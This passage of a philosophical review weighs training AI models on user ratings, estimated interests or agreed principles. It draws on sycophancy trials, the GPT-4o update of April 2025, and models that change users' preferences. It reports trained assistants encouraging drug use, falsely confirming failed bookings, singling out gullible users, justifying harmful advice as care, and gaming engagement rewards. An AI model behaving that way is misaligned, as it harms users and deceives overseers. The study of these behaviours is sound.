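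Other protections are more direct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know most about it. In an essay on justice, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms apply to AI systems, the systems must not only be publicly justified but also support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

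But someone has to choose between a vote, a veil of ignorance and a veto, and people may disagree about that choice too. Schuster and Kilov note that even a rational, informed and impartial person could object to a procedure because it differs from deliberative democracy. So a fair process can't get all its authority from an earlier fair process. Supporters can reply that the same is true of every constitution, and that the usual alternative is for a company to choose the principles alone.

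### What would the reward measure?

Agreement on a principle doesn't produce a training signal. A developer still has to have raters or a judge model assess whether each reply follows the principle, and an assistant can learn to get high ratings without following it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains that settling whose values count is not enough, because an AI system can also fail when its formal objective departs from the intended one or when people can't see what it is doing. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others, so LaCroix thinks institutions will have to keep reviewing AI systems and let affected communities contest decisions.

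Principles do have one advantage as a basis for rewards. Many of them set a condition that a reply either meets or fails. If a reply earns 1 point for naming the main risk and 0 otherwise, listing nine further risks earns nothing extra, so the assistant has less reason to give Mara too many warnings. When several replies earn the same score, the developer could reward the one Mara prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, since they expect an assistant to keep learning what each user prefers while the agreed norms govern how it uses that knowledge.

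## How far what users prefer departs from what benefits them

The choice of reward makes little practical difference if people nearly always prefer the replies that do them the most good. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure both how much people like an assistant and what happens to them after they use it. Most studies that attempt this vary how readily the assistant agrees with its users. People tend to prefer an agreeable assistant, but only up to a point. The evidence that this preference harms them is weaker and depends a good deal on what the researchers compared the agreeable assistant with.

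### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

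Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. A ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there is zero by design.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

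After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 1 point (25%) more certain that they were in the right and half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where conviction rose by as much as 62% and willingness to make amends fell by as much as 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. But participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return.

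A reward model fitted to these ratings would therefore give higher scores to the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Making the replies sound less warm, or telling participants that an AI system had written them, did not reduce the effect on participants' judgement. The effect may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

The live chats were more realistic than the imagined conflicts, but nobody knew who had been at fault in them, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. All of the experiments measured intentions immediately after a single exchange. Because they compared endorsement with disapproval, they don't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing.

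### Comparing agreement with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made the missing comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots. In their experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with a neutral chatbot.

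This suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. Alternatively, a neutral chatbot could make people as sure of themselves as a flattering one does, since Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as tacit approval. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that thought about the conflict without talking to any chatbot.

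Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group, though for different decisions. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

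The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected the advice to push people further apart. Moving closer together is not always an improvement, since a cautious investor and a bold one may both be choosing well. But on tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

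Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people learning to discount flattery. If Mara knows that her assistant praises every plan but mentions savings only when there is a problem, she can ignore the praise and heed the mention of savings. The extra-sycophantic chatbot drew people together less, perhaps because it flattered them more than they were used to, but it did not leave them further apart than deciding alone did. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than less frequent users did, as expected if discounting takes practice.

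The two lines of evidence may differ because the chatbot had different information in each. In the decision tasks, it could read the same instructions as the participant and point out something the participant had missed. In a quarrel, it gets only the user's account and can't supply the other person's. Mara's question about leaving her job falls in between. An assistant may have information on how often small businesses fail, but only her word for how much her customers have promised.

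### After several weeks

Harm or benefit from advice may take time to appear. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tracked 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

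The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Talking about problems rather than hobbies is therefore unlikely to cause large benefit or harm.

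The advice may still have been useful. Everyone in the study had a conversation, so the result shows only that advice about a problem improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. People who followed advice did improve more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. The questionnaires could also miss some benefits. If a warning persuades Mara to keep some savings in reserve, she may be no happier three weeks later, and benefit only when a customer fails to pay the following year.

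The researchers also removed potentially harmful messages before participants could see them, though these made up only 0.09% of what the model wrote. And one conversation is weak evidence about people who ask an assistant for advice every day.

In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

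Participants spent as much time with other people as before, but felt differently about it. With the neutral chatbot, they felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points. An assistant that understands people without effort may make their friends seem worse at understanding them. This is a real but small harm to users, and it needs confirmation because the researchers preregistered the measure as exploratory.

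The same trial found no sign of another suspected harm, that sycophantic chatbots inflate people's opinions of themselves. After three weeks of personal advice, participants with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves no further above the average person than those with a neutral one did. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes this effect in three experiments with more than 3,000 people in all, but those participants had short political discussions with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them.

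People can also keep coming back to a chatbot for reasons other than enjoyment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report trials with 3,534 people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it try more or less hard to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking models, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they liked the conversations. The month of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological and social health.

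People can keep wanting something after they have stopped liking it. This is a milder form of the problem in Quinn's example of a man who feels driven to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. A developer who rewards an AI system for return visits would reward it for making users want to come back, whether or not they still liked using it.

### How much agreement people want

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

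Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar division among 438 people who discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on the experiment, people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee points out that the experiment did not test whether anyone later made a better decision. People may have written more to the challenging chatbot because they were thinking harder about the problem, or just because they had to defend themselves.

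People like agreement only up to a point. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and became most attached to it. So a reward based on preferences may push assistants towards the amount of flattery that users find pleasant, rather than ever more of it, though that amount could still be more than is good for users.

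People may also want one thing from assistants in general but reward another in a particular reply. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In the survey, 77% wished AI were better at correcting them and offering other viewpoints. Some of them would presumably still have preferred the more flattering of two replies.

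Part of the explanation may be that people don't notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices used two chatbots for problem-solving, one more sycophantic than the other, and half noticed no difference between them. Someone who wants correction can't reward it if they can't tell which chatbot provides it. A developer who follows users' preferences could therefore give more weight to their general wish for correction than to their ratings of single replies, without estimating their interests.

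What people click on can depart even further from what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Its algorithm, which ranked posts by expected engagement, amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people more of what they already believed. Asking people what they wanted corrected much of the problem on Twitter, but it works less well for an assistant's advice, because people also say they prefer the agreeable reply.

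### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after giving users' ratings more influence in training. The new version flattered users noticeably more, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

In an explanation published on 2 May, which Lee summarises, OpenAI said one cause of the sycophancy was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal weakened the influence of the existing reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may increase sycophancy.

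A new signal with modest weight could be enough to do this. Suppose the old reward scores the balanced reply to Mara 0.4 above the flattering one, while the new thumbs-up signal scores the flattering reply 1 above the balanced one. In a weighted average, the balanced reply leads by 0.12 if the thumbs-up signal gets 20% of the weight, but trails by 0.02 if that signal gets 30%. Since training amplifies small leads, the assistant's behaviour could change abruptly.

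According to Lee, researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that human raters and reward models chose replies that matched a user's opinion more often than replies that did not. Both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

The update is good evidence that a preference-based proxy can make an assistant more sycophantic outside the laboratory, although the thumbs-up signal was only one of the causes that OpenAI named. The update does not show how much harm the flattery did, because OpenAI's account covers the model's behaviour and not its effects on users. OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged the behaviour to be bad, and in doing so chose to stop following one measure of what users liked.

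### Harm or no benefit

An assistant can do people no lasting good without harming them. Someone who watches a film on Friday is probably no healthier three weeks later, but nobody concludes that the film was harmful. Luettgau and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues mainly found a lack of lasting benefit, rather than harm. Their findings count against a company that promises to improve people's lives, but they don't show that people would be better off if developers rewarded something else. To show that, researchers would have to know what users could have done with the time, or how much good a different assistant would have done them.

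The evidence of harm is better where people had a goal of their own and flattery hindered them. The novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* wanted to solve a problem, and the sycophantic chatbot misled them about it. This could count as a harm on any of the main theories of well-being, whether because it frustrates a desire, prevents an achievement or makes the experience less pleasant. But the experiment was small, and Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger one found that a fairly sycophantic chatbot helped people with tasks that had correct answers. The results may differ because of how often each chatbot repeated a user's mistake instead of supplying something the user didn't know.

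The stakes can be much higher outside experiments. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, on its advice. The survey does not show how many of these decisions were mistakes, or how many people would have made them anyway.

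### Whose interests an apology serves

The findings of Cheng and colleagues are the hardest to classify, because an apology mainly benefits someone other than the user. Suppose Mara's sister lends her money for the business, Mara misses a repayment, and they quarrel. If the assistant assures Mara that her sister is being unreasonable, her sister gets no apology and may not get her money back. If Mara values the relationship and the quarrel ends it, she is worse off too, on nearly every theory of well-being. But if her sister would forgive her anyway, Mara may lose nothing, and the reassurance may have spared her an uncomfortable evening.

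An apology can be bad for the person who makes it. Someone with a controlling partner may already apologise too readily, and could benefit from an assistant that strengthened their belief that they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the imagined conflicts by choosing cases where outsiders agreed that the person was in the wrong. Willingness to apologise in those cases is a reasonable measure of how people treat others, but not of their own well-being.

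The experiments therefore weaken the case for stated preferences but add little to the case for estimated interests. A developer who optimised only Mara's interests would consider her sister only as far as the relationship mattered to Mara. Agreed principles fit the evidence better, because the sister would have a say in them and could insist that an assistant not say who is right after hearing only one side of a quarrel.

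### Where preference and benefit agree

For many requests, such as Mara's for a spreadsheet formula, users like the replies that benefit them. Mara won't give a thumbs-up to a formula that returns the wrong total, even if the reply is flattering.

Preferences and interests can also agree in more personal matters. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compared popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged the replies without knowing where they came from. They ranked both models above the most popular human reply for overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin for long-term benefit.

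GPT-4o scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The researchers included the older model because many users had publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back, and the judges' ratings suggest that these users were at least partly right about its advice. But the judges were only predicting benefit, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help. In a separate survey of 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friendly persona or an ordinary chatbot than with one that acted like a coach.

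*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports evidence from people dealing with a breakup of their own. After one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about it, they showed a lasting reduction in distress. They also liked the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 10, 94 users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 on average, compared with 5.80 among 109 people in a control group who only completed surveys. About 62% of users reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of the control group. Because the control group had no conversation, the comparison can't separate the effect of this method from the effect of talking to any sympathetic chatbot. But it does show that people can enjoy a conversation that challenges how they think, at least when they have come for that purpose.

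Personalisation may be another case where what users prefer departs from what benefits them. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model information about the user raised the share of users who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher, by 0.05, but the personalised advice did no better than a chat about hobbies.

In all these cases, users wanted the benefit itself and could feel some of it soon. But Mara, who asked about leaving her job, will not learn for months whether the advice was good, and until then the pleasant reply and the useful one may feel equally helpful.

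### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies compares assistants that differ only in the reward used to train them. Most researchers changed a model's instructions, which is cheaper and safer but doesn't show what training on a different reward would produce. Rewarding an assistant for serving users' interests might make it more candid or make it preachy.

A developer could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same prompts. One copy would learn from users' ratings, and the other from an estimate of long-term benefit, such as ratings that people give after they know the outcome. Both copies should end up equally far from the starting model, so that neither has had more training. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to one of the two copies, the starting model, or no assistant.

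Before meeting an assistant, each volunteer would write down their goals for the next six months and divide 100 points among them. Mara might give 50 points to keeping four months of savings, 30 to finding out whether the business can support her, and 20 to staying on good terms with her sister. If she achieves the first and the last, she scores 70. Volunteers set the goals themselves, so the researchers don't impose their own idea of a good life. The goals are also fixed in advance, so an assistant can't improve its score by persuading people to want less. The researchers should still ask at the end whether anyone has abandoned a goal for good reasons, and report those cases separately.

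The trial would need a fair number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For a difference of 0.2, the size of the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, that is about 390 in each group. For a difference of 0.1 it is about 1,570.

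The researchers should also count people who stop using their assistant. Suppose 80% of users keep using the copy trained on preferences and gain 10 points each, while only 40% keep using the copy trained on interests and gain 15 each. If those who leave gain nothing, the average gain across all users is 8 points for the first copy and 6 for the second. The second copy gives better advice but does less good overall because more people stop using it, which the researchers would miss if they compared only the remaining users.

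| Copy that users rate higher | Copy with which they achieve more of their goals | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences | Trained on preferences | Ratings are a good proxy, at least for these goals |
| Trained on preferences | Trained on interests | Following ratings has a cost, and the difference in points measures it |
| Trained on preferences | No clear difference | The developer can give people the copy they like better |
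| Trained on interests | Trained on interests | Ratings given during training failed to predict what users would like after longer use |

The gap between what users prefer and what benefits them could vary with what they use the AI for, so the researchers would have to report results for careers, quarrels and companionship separately. They would also need to contact other people the advice affected. If Mara achieves all her goals but her sister never gets her money back, Mara's score of 100 leaves out her sister's loss.

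## When training changes what users want

An assistant that learns from users' ratings can raise them by giving people more of what they already want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Similarly, a cook can win more praise by cooking better food or by getting diners used to more salt. Training makes an assistant repeat whatever tends to come before high scores, so it can learn to change people even if nobody at the company intends this.

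### Ten rounds of feedback

Suppose Mara shows her assistant a draft of her business plan each week for ten weeks and rates each reply from 0 to 1. A candid assistant points out weaknesses, and she rates every reply 0.6, for a total of 6.0. A flattering assistant begins with mild praise, and she rates each of the first three replies 0.5. By then she has come to want praise, and the assistant praises her more strongly, so she rates each of the other seven replies 0.9. Its total is 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8, so training on her total approval favours flattery.

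Before her preferences changed, Mara would have disliked the stronger praise and given it only 0.2. By her original standards, the flattering assistant is worth 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.9, less than half as much as the candid one.

Flattery increases the total reward only if training counts enough rounds. The flattering assistant is 0.3 behind after three rounds, level after four, and ahead from the fifth. If training counted only the first four rounds, the assistant would gain nothing by changing Mara.

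Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations mathematically. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system acts, its action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the state s and θ:

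(s, θ) → action → (s′, θ′)

reward = R_θ(s, action, s′)

Here the state is Mara's business plan, and θ includes her taste for praise. One could treat θ as part of the state, but one would still have to choose which version of Mara should score the replies. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by the standards of every version of the person.

In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this −100 at first, but once he believed the theories he would rate further exposure +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

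### Whose standards should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows three of them applied to Mara, assuming that by the end she would rate the early, mild praise 0.7 in hindsight.

| Standards | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Mara's before the first round | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Current: Mara's in each round | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Final: Mara's after the tenth round | 6.0 | 8.4 |

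A recommender system that adds up clicks uses current standards, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under final standards, objections that the person has since dropped don't count, so a system has even more reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles using final standards, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

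Judging an AI system by the user's initial standards protects Mara from flattery, but it can also keep people from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

Judging outcomes by a user's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he became.

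Another possible rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is that a system should act only in ways that every version of the person it could produce considers at least as good as having no system. Suppose Mara's original self values working without an assistant at 4.0 over the ten rounds, and her flattery-loving self values it at 3.0. The flattering assistant fails because her original self gives it only 2.9. The candid assistant passes if her flattery-loving self gives it 4.0. But if that self disliked criticism enough to give it 2.0, the candid assistant would fail too, and Mara would get no assistant because a self she might never become objected. Carroll and colleagues accept that this rule is often too cautious, and in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing.

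Shortening the period over which training counts rewards is not a general solution either. Clickbait gets a click today but loses trust later, so a system trained only on the next reward will choose it. OpenAI had a similar problem with its flattering update to GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could encourage flattery that they come to want, because changing Mara earns her assistant more reward only over a longer period.

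### What models have learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained AI assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The assistants were small models that are now several generations old, mainly Llama-3-8B. Within a few rounds of training, they learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. They also learned to tell users that their trip was booked when the booking tool had failed.

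In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Some of this information hinted that a user was gullible, but the assistant also targeted these users without such hints.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models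 and the original.

In most of these settings, the assistant exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had rather than giving them new preferences. The case closest to Mara's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave the assistant higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Real users may also be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also relies on simulated audiences, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

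Later evidence comes from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the user did not want to leave. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. The model gamed its reward, but the experiment did not test whether users' preferences changed.

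*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta developed chatbots for social conversation, describes a more cautious use of such signals. The developers used predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued chatting to select training examples, but left their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem. They also became wary of large gains on their reward models. The reward model based on user conversations scored one version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim to keep that 70.7% figure below 65%. This limit can catch mistakes in a reward model, but not a chatbot that makes people want more of its company, because engagement would rise too.

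In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs about reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent personal messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings don't show that Claude changed what users wanted, because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, some people may simply like to defer to others.

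The best evidence that assistants can change preferences comes from a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues with 2,028 people in the United Kingdom. At first, people rated models that tried to form a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than models that kept their distance. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people found the friendlier models less engaging than before and the others more engaging. Yet people who had used the friendlier models were 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People who had only a single conversation showed no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly model instead of a distant one, one more will come to want the model more even as they like it less.

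This differs from Mara's case, where approval rises as her preferences change. Compared with a developer who rewarded only first impressions, one who rewarded ratings over the whole month would have less reason to make an assistant friendly, and one who rewarded return visits might have more.

None of these studies shows the whole process, in which changing people's preferences raises the reward and training therefore leads the assistant to change them. To look for it, a developer could randomly assign people to the trained assistant or an earlier version for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same set of replies. If the group that used the trained assistant rated flattery higher, the assistant would have changed their standards. The developer could then check whether training had favoured the replies that caused the change.

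### Would rewarding interests help?

An interest-based proxy avoids part of the problem. If a developer rewards replies that mention serious risks, Mara's growing taste for praise doesn't raise the score. But many estimates of interests depend on what people report about their lives. Suppose Mara hopes to earn $60,000 a year from her business but earns $30,000. An assistant could make her more satisfied with her life by helping her find customers or by convincing her that $30,000 is plenty. Lowering her hopes may be easier, and a satisfaction questionnaire could give both approaches the same score. An assistant that lowered her hopes would be producing the kind of adaptive preferences that are a poor measure of what people are owed.

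An assistant could also change a user's questionnaire answers while her circumstances stay the same. In a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives. In another of their experiments, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort. If the reward were a questionnaire score, training might instead produce an assistant that makes people judge their relationships more favourably.

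Objective measures are harder to influence in this way, but they create a different incentive to change people. An assistant rewarded when Mara's savings grow gets more reward if she becomes too timid to spend them. Carroll and colleagues argue that pursuing any single standard a developer treats as correct can also change people, even if that standard is what an idealised version of the person would want. Sometimes it moves people further from the standard.

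Objective measures also miss what the person cares about. If Mara spends half her savings to care for her father and considers it the best decision she ever made, her bank balance shows only a loss. A developer could ask her which measures matter to her and let her revise the list, but the assistant could then influence her revisions.

Developers also cannot rely on a model's explanation that it is acting for someone's good. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in writing before replying, the models nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not show how the models chose their replies, but a reviewer who checked it only for concern about users would have found that concern in nearly every case.

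### Which changes count as learning

A good teacher changes what students want, and a good assistant may too. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can fit different situations. For example, few people would object if the system introduced Bob to opera, which he hated at first and later loved.

Whether a change in what someone wants counts as learning depends on how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI system should follow a new moral preference if it reflects a person's considered judgement, and may sometimes ignore one that the person formed without weighing all the information. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an interaction leads someone to less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. On either view, Mara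 is learning if she stops wanting to grow quickly because her accounts show that small regular customers pay more reliably than large ones, but not if she stops wanting criticism because the assistant falsely told her that her critics are jealous.

A change that involves no false belief is harder to classify, as when Mara gets used to praise. One test is whether she would still endorse the change after hearing how it happened and what the assistant gained from it. Her new taste might bias her answer, so it also matters whether she chose the experience beforehand. People who sign up for a music course agree to have their tastes changed, even though they can't know exactly how. But prior agreement isn't enough, since Derek would have agreed to become a poet.

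A new preference of Mara's is also more suspect if it raises the assistant's reward, just as advice is more suspect if the adviser earns a commission on it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. It accepts that a system that knows each user well has more power to cause this.

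Developers could also limit how much an assistant changes people, whatever the cause. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a person's preferences can change at each step and in total over a given period. If the developer measures change by how Mara would rate the same strong praise, her rating rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, so a total limit of 0.3 would rule out the flattering assistant. But the same kind of limit could block useful advice. If Mara learns that her savings will last four months instead of ten, she may reverse her plans overnight, with good reason. A large shift is therefore a reason to examine what the assistant told her, but it doesn't prove that the assistant did anything wrong.

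## Whether a developer may impose a proxy that some users reject

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to serve users' long-term interests, and most users benefit. Three users still object. Daniel is an ascetic who sleeps on the floor and eats one plain meal a day. When he asks for help with his routine, the assistant suggests ways to make it more comfortable. Ruth is waiting for an exam result and asks for a little reassurance every evening. She knows the assistant can't tell how she did, but it answers that reassurance tends to prolong anxiety. Owen's doctor has told him to eat more salt for a circulatory condition, but the assistant keeps giving him low-salt recipes because most people eat too much salt.

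Daniel denies that comfort is good for him. Ruth accepts that she might be better off without the reassurance, but says the choice is hers. Owen objects that the developer is guessing what is good for him based on other people. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others. Better medical data would help answer Owen's, but even a perfect estimate of Ruth's interests would not show that the developer may act on it against her wishes.

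### A different idea of a good life

Several theories of well-being support Daniel. On a desire theory, comfort does not benefit him if he knows what he is giving up and doesn't want it. If comfort doesn't appeal to him, it also fails the requirement that a person's good be able to engage them. A hedonist could say that Daniel would ache less in a bed, but would also have to count the satisfaction he gets from doing without one. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Buddhist traditions understand flourishing as freedom from craving rather than an accumulation of pleasant experiences. They accept that anyone who aligns an AI system does so from some cultural standpoint, and that many people will find the result less than ideal or even harmful.

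In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Both "weak" and "strong" paternalists would restrain a man who is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float, but only a strong paternalist would restrain him if he were jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Mara's false belief about her savings resembles the first case, while Daniel's way of life resembles the second. The assistant could warn Daniel that long fasts may make him faint, since fainting would interrupt a practice he cares about. The developer would need a much stronger justification to have the assistant coax him towards a softer bed.

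### What is wrong with paternalism

Ruth is accusing the developer of paternalism, and her complaint does not depend on any theory of well-being. Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only for their own good. Clear cases include threats, lies, and withholding information that the person has a right to.

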